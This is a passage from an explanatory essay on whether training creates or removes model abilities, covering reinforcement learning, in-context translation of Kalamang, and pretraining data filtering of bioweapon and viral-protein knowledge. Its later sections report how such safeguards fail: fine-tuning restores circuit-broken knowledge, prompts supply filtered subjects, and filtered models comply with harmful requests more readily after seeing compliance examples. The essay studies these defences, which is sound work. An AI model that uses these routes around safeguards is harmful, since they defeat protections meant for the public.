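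Yang then tested models on 1,060 new problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters crossed over, leading their base model by 8 and 11 points with one attempt but trailing it by 2 points with 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss. Some of the tests had little power to detect a small loss, so these results don't rule out crossovers elsewhere.

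The losses came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems on which training had locked the model into repeating a wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first 105 times and the second never. When Yang gave the trained models up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, they still failed on most of the locked problems. Further training can therefore hide an ability so thoroughly that a strong hint doesn't bring it out, and testing only the finished model could miss what its base model can do.

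The opposing view is that making existing skills more reliable can amount to a new ability, because gains at each step compound. This may have happened in Kimi's hacking. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that raising the success rate on each step of a five-step problem from 30 to 70 per cent raises the chance of solving the whole problem from 0.24 to 17 per cent. They trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps.

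Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. With a 0.24 per cent chance of success per attempt, it would have a 27 per cent chance of solving the five-step problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 91 per cent chance in 1,000. But with ten steps, it would succeed about once in 170,000 attempts, compared with about once in 35 for the trained model.

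Reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that the model never solves during training. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training strengthens or weakens each one according to

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (standard deviation + a small constant)

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by fine-tuning models on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the models could solve in 256 attempts. They then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated both steps over three rounds. The average score with 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement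 learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So few solutions can't contain much new mathematics, which suggests that some of the ability was probably within the models' reach even where 256 attempts had failed.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the result depends on what the base model can already do. In experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning could fail even when a model reliably performed every step, if it never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps made large gains possible. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that the starting point mattered. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved its scores with both 1 and 32 attempts, but if the model was fine-tuned first, reinforcement learning mainly sharpened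 what it already did.

Models trained with reinforcement learning produce new combinations of skills more easily than new strategies. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and used combinations of operations that had not appeared in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved separate mathematical skills but left accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

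A filter that removes worked examples of a complex task may therefore only delay the model in learning that task, if it still learns the steps and later training rewards it for combining them. Missing facts are harder to recover this way. Wang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may not give a model new knowledge, and a reward shows only whether an answer was right. A model that had never read when a company was founded would have to guess the year correctly before it could learn it from rewards.

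## Prompts that supply knowledge the model lacks

If a model lacks a fact, such as a company's founding year, a user can put it in the prompt. Supplying a whole language this way is much harder, but people teach themselves languages from dictionaries, translated sentences and grammars, and many models can now process all of these in a single prompt. Through in-context learning, a dictionary entry in the prompt can make the right translation of a word probable even if the word never appeared in the model's training data.

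### A prompt for translating Kalamang

Researchers often test this with Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, Kalamang is almost absent from pretraining corpora and has no close relative that many people speak. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, analyse a Kalamang sentence that begins "bal se sorat na", which means "the dog ate the fish". "Bal" means dog, "se" marks something as already done, "sorat" is "sor" (fish) with an ending that marks it as the object, and "na" means consume.

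*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) includes the template used to help models translate sentences. The prompt for Kalamang opens with a line or two about which language family Kalamang belongs to and where people speak it, then gives the direction of translation and the sentence itself.

The prompt then lists two dictionary entries for each word, each with a part of speech and an English translation. The software that assembles the prompt picks the entries that share the longest sequence of letters with the word, in the same order but possibly with gaps. If the dictionary doesn't list "sorat", for example, the software may pick "sor", which shares three letters with it. The same method selects up to five translated sentences. If one of them contains another noun ending in "-at", the model can compare the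 sentence with its translation and work out what the ending does.

The prompt then includes two unedited passages from a grammar of Kalamang. These may explain the ending or may only contain similar words. Last comes the sentence again, with an instruction to reason step by step before translating it.

A model translating from Kalamang into English could almost do without the grammar. Given the words "dog", "already", "fish" and "eat", it can guess who ate whom and write the English sentence. To translate into Kalamang, it has to put the verb last and add the right ending, and knowing English doesn't help it do either.

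### The Kalamang benchmark

Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models a word list, a few hundred translated sentences and extracts from a roughly 500-page grammar of Kalamang by Eline Visser, a linguist and co-author of the benchmark. The best model scores were 44.7 chrF into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. Tanzer learned Kalamang from the same materials, reading the grammar for more than ten hours and consulting the other materials while translating over several weeks, and scored 51.6 into English and 57.0 into Kalamang.

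Later models could take in the whole book. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, give the score for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The others come from *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company MiniMax, and Meta's *Llama 4*. All are chrF scores for translation into Kalamang:

| Model | No material | Half the book | Whole book |
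|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | – | 59.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 42.2 | 39.7 |

Gemini beat Tanzer by 2 points, but this is weak evidence that it learned the language better. The test has only 50 sentences in each direction, which Aycock and colleagues call short and easy, and Tanzer may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. Llama 4 Maverick scored 46.7 when translating into English with the whole book, slightly above the best model of 2023 but below Tanzer. The newer models all date from 2024 or 2025, so today's may do better.

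The second half of the book made little difference, though both Llama models did worse with it. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a shortened version of the book, included with the benchmark, that contains the chapters the benchmark's creators considered most important for translation. If the half-book prompts used that version, the remaining chapters probably contained little else that would help.

Claude's score of 20.2 without any material is high enough to suggest that its training data included some Kalamang. Visser's grammar is free to download, so web scrapes may well include it. If so, the prompt may partly have helped Claude recognise a language already in its training data. This explanation is less likely for MiniMax's model, whose score rose from 6.0 to 51.6.

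### Examples or explanations

A grammar book contains translated examples as well as explanations, and a model could learn from either. Aycock and colleagues separated the two by hand and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of 1.5 Pro. They scored 100 sentences in each direction with chrF++, a version of chrF that also takes word order into account:

| Material in the prompt | Approximate tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
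|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but for translation into English they helped as much as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this lead to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, scores rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared somewhere in the prompt, and the whole book did no better than that trend predicted. Vocabulary may also be why the explanations alone at least doubled the scores, since an explanation of an ending has to mention some words that take it. When the team laid out the examples neatly, each with a word-by-word analysis, the whole book's lead shrank to 0.7 points.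 A test of this size could easily miss a small benefit from the explanations, but a large one is unlikely.

Adding a grammar book to the prompt can make translation worse if the model already knows some of the language. Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani with no reference material in the prompt, 25.8 with only the examples from a Guarani grammar book, and 22.2 with the whole book.

Examples also helped more than grammars in other studies. Hus and Anastasopoulos tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages in 2024. Shaw and colleagues report that it did better with a dictionary and translated sentences than with the full grammar in all but three cases. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, nevertheless describe some of the translations into English made with a dictionary and the full grammar as almost usable. Shaw and colleagues also tested models on Kanuri, a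 language with about 9.7 million speakers, mainly in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. Translated sentences again helped most, and a grammar alone helped, but not enough. Human judges found that the models conveyed the meaning better than they followed the grammar.

A few well-chosen examples can provide most of the benefit. Parshakov (2026), in *A Komi-Yazva-Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol*, had models translate an endangered language of Russia with zero, four and eight similar example sentences in the prompt. Four examples helped consistently, and another four added little.

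But a better score doesn't always mean that the model has learned some of the language. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, had models sort sentences in 20 poorly covered languages into seven topics. Where accuracy had been below 30 per cent, adding one similar sentence and its English translation to the prompt raised it by over 22 percentage points on average. A randomly chosen sentence often lowered it. A similar sentence is likely to be on the same topic, so the model may just have inferred the topic from the English translation.

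### Invented languages with French and Latin grammar

The Kalamang results don't show whether models can't learn from explanations or had little need to. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) tested this with invented languages, which no model could have read in training.

They made these languages by enciphering French and Latin, replacing each letter with another letter or a pair of letters. The replacements are consistent within a language, which preserves the grammar. In one of the languages, "les grands chevaux" ("the large horses") becomes "cgçà harwdeçà jeugzorvàt". Each of the 1,400 test items had its own cipher. For half of the French items, they also reversed the order of the letters, which turns endings into prefixes.

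The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, always received dictionary entries for the words it needed. Some prompts added translated examples from a grammar, and others added the grammar passages that contained those examples. Apart from some leniency about word order, a translation counted only if it was exactly right. These are the percentages of correct translations into the invented languages when the model reasoned step by step:

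| Task | Dictionary only | With examples | With grammar passages | With grammar passages, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French plural nouns | 0 | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| The same with masculine adjectives | 0 | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| The same with feminine adjectives | 0 | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| All Latin tasks | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All 14 tasks | 0 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 62.9 |

The zeros in the first column suggest that the model did not recognise the enciphered words as French. If it had, it could have used its knowledge of French. The grammar passages included the same examples as the examples-only prompts, so the rise from 15 to 66 per cent on plural nouns came from the explanations. But the model did poorly when a task required several rules. For a feminine plural adjective, it had to form the feminine from the masculine form in the dictionary and then make it plural, and it succeeded only 3 per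 cent of the time.

Marmonier and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 examples in newly enciphered languages, most of them with the reasoning written out. This raised the average to 62.9 per cent with the grammar passages, but it stayed under 2 per cent with examples alone. The model had become much better at applying explanations, but only for the French rules it had practised. It did not improve on the Latin-based languages, and its accuracy at translating them into English fell from about 10 to 1 per cent.

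These results are compatible with those of Aycock and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. If a model writes "les grands chevals" instead of "les grands chevaux", it gets no credit under exact matching but most of the credit under chrF, since 14 of the 16 letters are right. A model can therefore score well on overlap mainly by finding the right words, which a dictionary and examples can supply. Marmonier and colleagues gave the model all the words and the relevant passage, so their test depended almost entirely on applying the rules.

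### Grammars written as formal rules

In Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, the prompt contains only rules and a sentence to translate, with no example translations. Each rule has two halves, one for each language. The paper illustrates this with English and Japanese:

| English | Japanese |
|---|---|
| sentence = subject + verb phrase | sentence = subject + verb phrase |
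| verb phrase = verb + object | verb phrase = object + verb |
| I | watashi wa |
| open | akemasu |
| the box | hako wo |

To translate "I open the box" into Japanese, a model identifies the subject, verb and object, puts the object before the verb, and replaces each part to get "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". The tests used pairs of artificial languages with invented words. The grammars had from 25 to nearly 10,000 rules, including those for individual words, and the sentences had from 3 to 50 words. Only exact translations counted as correct.

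OpenAI's GPT-5 was almost perfect with the shortest sentences and smallest grammars. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, about the size that Petty and colleagues think a human language needs. It also fell noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. Some of the drop on longer sentences would happen even if the model were equally reliable on every word, because more words give it more chances to make a mistake.

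Word order had almost no effect on translation, even when the target language put the object first and the subject last, as fewer than 1 per cent of languages do. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target language, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. GPT-5 seems to have had more trouble finding entries in a long list than rearranging a sentence. Verb endings that agree with the subject also made translation harder, especially when only the target language had them.

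The writing system made a large difference, even though the grammar stayed the same. GPT-5 did best in Latin script, worse in Cyrillic and worse still in Hebrew, and it never produced an exact translation in Hebrew with vowel marks. That last result could be partly an artefact, because computers can store the same marks in different orders, and an exact comparison would treat these as different. The characters a model has read in training therefore affect how well it can use a prompt, even when the prompt supplies every word.

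Petty and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that models can't translate from a description alone. But GPT-5 is newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and formal rules are clearer than a linguist's prose, so either difference could explain GPT-5's success.

### Training a model to use the prompt

Models can get better at using such material in general. In a study from June 2026, Šnajdr and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts like the one described above. The training data covered four varieties of Romansh (a minority language of Switzerland) and seven other languages with published grammars. One copy of the model received supervised training, which makes each token of the correct translation more probable. Another received reinforcement learning, in which it attempted each translation eight times and the reward for each attempt was its chrF score.

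The team then tested both copies on Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, none of which had appeared in this training. These are average chrF scores on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Test | Original model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained Romansh varieties, full prompt | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| The same, without the language material | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
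| Five new languages, full prompt | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| The same, without the language material | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Supervised training probably did better on Romansh because it shows the model every word of the right answer, so the model can store word pairs in its weights. A reward is a single number for the whole translation and doesn't indicate which words were wrong. Without the dictionary, examples and grammar, the supervised model still scored 0.46, which suggests it had memorised much of the vocabulary. The supervised model also scored higher on two Romansh varieties left out of training, 0.55 to 0.48. These varieties are closely related to the others, so the stored vocabulary would have helped.

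That vocabulary did not help with unrelated languages, and the supervised model had also become worse at using the prompt. On average across the five new languages, it scored lower with the material than without it. It scored 0.29 on Kalamang, up from the original model's 0.26, but between 0.01 and 0.06 on each of the other four. With scores that low, it may often have written in the wrong language or translated hardly anything. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern, averaging 0.14 before training, 0.09 after supervised training and 0.24 after reinforcement learning.

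Reinforcement learning beat supervised training on all five languages, but only when the prompt contained the material. One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold". With the full prompt, the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold". When the prompt lacked the material, the translation was "Rustam sees and hears the sound", which matches the original only in the name.

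To find out which material mattered, Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with parts of the prompt removed from both training and testing. The score for translation into Kalamang was 0.35 with the full prompt. Removing the grammar again made the least difference, lowering the score to 0.33, compared with 0.27 without the example sentences and 0.26 without the dictionary.

Much of the ability was there before this training. The original model scored 0.26 on Kalamang with the full prompt, and a model trained without the material scored 0.28 when given the material in the test. Training with the material raised this to 0.35, still far below the 0.59 that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached with the whole book.

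The five languages Šnajdr and colleagues used were new to this round of training, but the model may have seen them before. Aycock and colleagues, for instance, count Guarani as a language models have already seen. Šnajdr and colleagues also used chrF as both the reward and the test, with no human judges, so some of the improvement could be a closer match in letters but not in meaning.

### Leaving out a subject but not the ability to learn it

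These tests call for skills such as looking up a word, copying it and following a pattern, which are useful for almost any kind of text. A model can even learn to pick up patterns from context without training on real text. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) introduces a model trained only on artificial sequences. When it was given Wikipedia text in six languages, its predictions kept improving as the text went on, even though its weights were fixed. Even with a million bytes of context, about 200,000 English words, it predicted the text less well than ordinary language models do. Predicting text is also much easier than understanding it. But the model's ability to learn from context can't have come from text about any particular subject, so no subject filter could have removed it.

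A model trained without a subject therefore doesn't remember facts about it, but can still learn about it from text in the prompt. The model talkie could adapt Python functions in its prompt although its corpus should have contained no programming, and models trained on text filtered for hazardous biology can still use biology text that a user supplies. To remove this ability, a developer would have to make the model worse at reading in general, which would make it much less useful for nearly every other purpose.

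Filtering still makes the subject harder to use, because someone has to find the right text and fit it into the prompt. This is less of an obstacle for a short procedure with clear steps in familiar words, which is like the small grammars that GPT-5 handled almost perfectly. A field with thousands of specialised terms, or one whose problems require many rules in succession, is more like the large grammars and the feminine adjectives, where supplying the right text was often not enough.

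## Removing a subject by filtering documents

Moonshot removed hacking material from a model that had already finished one round of pretraining, and most of the hacking ability remained. Filtering should work better if a developer does it before training begins and the subject consists mainly of specialised facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of this.

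The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. They wanted the model not to learn anything related to biological weapons, which was their forget domain. Everything else was the retain domain, which the model should still learn. To avoid handling dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for the forget domain. It is a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but that a person would need as background.

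### A keyword list and a classifier

WMDP-Bio also came with 24,453 scientific papers on the forget domain and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, list the specialised terms in about 15,000 of the forget-domain papers. In a second pass, the model discarded terms that were not closely related to the subject. The team also dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178. A simple program then flagged every document in the training corpus that contained two or more of these terms.

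The team then ran the flagged documents through a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. Experts had labelled almost only scientific papers, but the same facts can appear online in lectures, articles and exam questions, so the team used another model to rewrite papers in those forms. The classifier estimated the probability that each flagged document belonged to the forget domain, and the team removed any document for which the estimate was above 0.0105, or about 1 per cent.

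Searching for keywords takes almost no computing. It cleared more than 91 per cent of the documents for training, so the slower classifier only had to check the rest. Building and running the whole pipeline took 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model.

On labelled test documents that included web pages, the keyword list had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. The team did not measure either figure on the real corpus, where precision was probably much lower. The keyword list alone removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. Removing only those that the classifier rated more likely than not to be on the subject reduced the share to 0.94 per cent. If the classifier was about right, only one in nine of the documents the keyword list removed was on the subject. Even the two steps together, with the cautious threshold, removed a news story about oil prices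 during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

If 1 per cent of the 410 million documents in the corpus were on the subject, a keyword list with 98 per cent recall would miss over 70,000 of them, about three times the number of papers the team started from. But each missed document would contain at most one of the 6,178 terms, and a page with so little of the technical vocabulary is unlikely to explain much of the science. For a specialised subject, a filter of this kind tends to miss the least informative text. A language filter can miss the most informative text, because the foreign phrases it misses often have an English translation beside them.

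### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, contained more scientific papers and instructions. The models were identical except for the filtering. To reach 550 billion tokens, the filtered models were trained twice on a little of the remaining text.

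The team compared two main filters. The strong filter used only the keyword list throughout. The weak filter did the same on the web text but added the classifier for the annealing stage, where it removed 4.96 per cent of the documents, compared with 9.36 per cent for the strong filter.

Scoring the models was difficult because many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for choosing at random. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50 and 55 per cent.

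The team repaired the test in two ways. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options. For each question, they measured how probable the model found each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. This version had 1,076 questions, because some questions make no sense without the options (one answer might be "both A and D"). These are the results in per cent:

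| Filter | Forget domain, multiple choice | Forget domain, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On multiple choice, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead may come from guessing based on the options. Llama 3.3, one of three models shown only the options, answered 696 of the original 1,273 questions correctly. The team dropped 405 of those 696, which leaves Llama 3.3 with 291 correct out of 868, or 34 per cent, about what the filtered models scored when they could see the questions. The other two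 models shown only the options would have scored 29 and 27 per cent on the same 868 questions, so guessing from the options could still beat chance.

The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving them unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To test this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points on the forget domain, so the gap between them hardly changed.

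Filtering did little harm elsewhere. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a test of 57 school and professional subjects, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points after the extra multiple-choice training, so the test seems unusually sensitive to the mix of training text. The higher average is therefore probably not a benefit of removing biology.

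*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post accompanying the paper, says the authors were surprised that removing roughly a tenth of the documents did so little damage. They came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

### Further training on the subject

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so O'Brien and colleagues tested how much further training the removal would withstand. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. It trains the model to scramble its internal activity on text about the subject to be removed, but not on other text. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well, though circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple choice and filtering gave lower scores when the answer options were hidden.

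The team then fine-tuned the models on papers about the subject they were meant not to know, for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training. The filtered models also improved, but EleutherAI reports that they remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. UK AISI says filtering resists this kind of fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added after the original training.

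In a second test, the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the forget domain unchanged. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught a model the specialised facts in the test, so circuit breaking must have left those facts in the weights, hidden but recoverable by almost any further training. The filtered models had to learn the facts from new text, which is much slower. The 305 million tokens amounted to two passes through the papers, so a model saw a fact that appeared in only one paper just twice, probably too few times to learn it reliably.

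O'Brien and colleagues do not present 10,000 steps as a large amount, since someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly continue for a few thousand more at little extra cost. They claim that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering, not that it would withstand any amount of good data. They suggest that finding such data would be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum probably overstates the cost of collecting text, because it includes writing test questions, which an attacker would not need. However, dangerous text may be harder to obtain than the papers in those datasets.

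The team also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with incorrect information and mixed the results into the annealing data. This slightly slowed later learning on the multiple-choice test, but on the other tests it was more likely to raise the model's score on the forget domain than to lower it. The false text couldn't have taught the model correct facts, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the model familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, some of the improvement after fine-tuning on the real papers may also have come from familiarity, and the filtered models may have relearned less than their scores suggest.

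### Using the subject when the prompt supplies it

The filtered models could still use text on the subject when it appeared in a prompt. To test this, the team had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of one of the papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when they saw only the question, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap exists because the best answers draw on both the prompt and what a model already knows.

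This was an easy reading test because the team had asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial. Using a long paper to solve a new problem would be harder, and missing background knowledge might matter more there.

Circuit breaking did make the models worse at using the abstracts, so adding it to a filtered model gave better protection overall than either method alone. But every combination failed when the team both fine-tuned the model on the subject and put the relevant text in the prompt.

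How much this weakness matters depends on who controls the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right text could also read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for a reader who couldn't understand the text alone. A company that runs its model on its own servers could even benefit from the weakness, by keeping sensitive papers in a separate database and letting the model consult them only for users the company trusts.

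### Knowledge and tendencies

In 2025, Maini and colleagues and, separately, Li and colleagues (not the Li of the founding-year example) removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. Both teams suggested that a model may need training on harmful text to recognise and avoid it.

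O'Brien and colleagues tested this with two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one. It was much more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained examples of compliance.

One hypothesis is that filtering is suited to removing knowledge but not propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of training documents, and a model that has never read them can't easily come up with them. Rudeness and willingness to go along with a harmful request don't require precise information. A model can pick up an insulting tone from a few lines in the prompt and produce it with vocabulary learned from novels and news reports.

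The proposal fits both sets of results, but the evidence for it is indirect because the two sets of models differed in size, training data and later training as well as in what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also caution against extending the results from such small models to the most advanced ones. A cleaner test would apply each kind of filter to the same corpus and train otherwise identical models on the two filtered versions.

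The division between facts and tendencies also leaves out skills, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking. WMDP-Bio mainly tests factual recall, so a filtered model that scores low on it might still be able to work through a practical problem in the same field.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built six kinds of classifier and put more effort into comparing them.

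The simplest filter measured how densely names from a list of sensitive terms occurred in a document. Another, called FastText, learned from labelled examples which words and pairs of words tended to appear in harmful documents. A third was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. A fourth used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written description of harmful content to flag documents that matched.

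The last two relied on prediction. The team specialised a model in harmful text, either by fine-tuning it or by putting harmful documents in its prompt, and compared it with an ordinary model on each document:

score = (ordinary model's error) − (specialised model's error)

If the specialised model predicts a document much better, the document probably resembles the harmful text it has seen.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some by answering harmless and harmful questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Claude over a whole corpus would have been too expensive, so they used the small model for the main filter and tried adding Claude as a second check.

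When Claude was added as a second check, filtering no longer reduced harmful knowledge and even increased it slightly. Chen and colleagues think this happened because real web pages differ too much from the invented documents on which Claude had scored well. Claude may also have had an advantage in that test because it had written the documents itself. Adding the list of sensitive names made no consistent difference, so the team kept only the small fine-tuned model.

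They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original data and one on the filtered data, with the same number of documents in each. At the threshold they preferred, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Because random guessing would give 25 per cent, Chen and colleagues describe this as a cut of 33 per cent:

1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so filtering could not lower its score much. On all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, including the guessable ones, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8 per cent and their strongly filtered one 39.9. By the same formula, filtering cut the lead over chance by 46 per cent. The figures are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic's test may have covered other subjects and the company describes its model's size only as medium.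 Anthropic's filter was also probably more selective than O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list, which removed one document in twelve, but Chen and colleagues do not report how much text Anthropic's filter removed.

The filter did not significantly lower scores on any test of harmless ability, including general chemistry and biology, which Chen and colleagues considered most at risk from an overly broad filter. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. They left for future work the question of whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

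Both experiments leave developers with a difficult choice about how broad to make the filter. A narrow filter spares neighbouring science but may also spare much of the knowledge a person would need to cause harm, because textbooks and ordinary research papers contain it too. A filter broad enough to remove that knowledge would make the model less useful to biologists and chemists. MMLU scores are a poor measure of this loss, because most of the test's subjects have nothing to do with biology and its biology questions are at school or college level, well below the work for which a scientist would want help.

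### Filtering proteins from viruses

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of human language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters. Developers usually release the weights of such models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing viral proteins from the pretraining data would keep a model from learning about them. UK AISI took part in this study too.

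Filtering proteins avoids many of the errors of filtering text, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. The team could therefore select viral proteins by their labels instead of guessing from the content. They compared several filters. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11 per cent of the entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, 4.8 per cent of the entries. The team trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens.

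The tests covered three tasks: filling in hidden letters in a protein's sequence, predicting how a mutation affects a protein, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering made every model worse at filling in hidden letters in viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. It had a significant effect on mutation predictions only in the two largest models.

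The effect of filtering grew with model size because filtered models gained less from being larger. The mutation task's score is the rank correlation between a model's predictions and laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the score rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as models grew when they removed single tokens from ordinary text.

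Most of the damage was in one family of viruses, which accounted for about 78 per cent of the largest model's loss on the fill-in task among the families with enough test data. The unfiltered models also predicted this family best. For several others, filtering made almost no difference to mutation predictions, perhaps because the unfiltered models had learned little about them. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that ESM-2, the kind of model they chose, is relatively poor at viral proteins. Filtering might have had a larger effect on a better model, and a more even one across families.

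Removing some families had little effect on what a model learned about the rest, so a model seems to need data on a particular family to predict its proteins well. Filtering is therefore selective, but a developer has to know in advance which families to remove. Broader filters reduced overall performance on viral proteins somewhat more. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries increased the loss on the fill-in task by a factor of 1.6.

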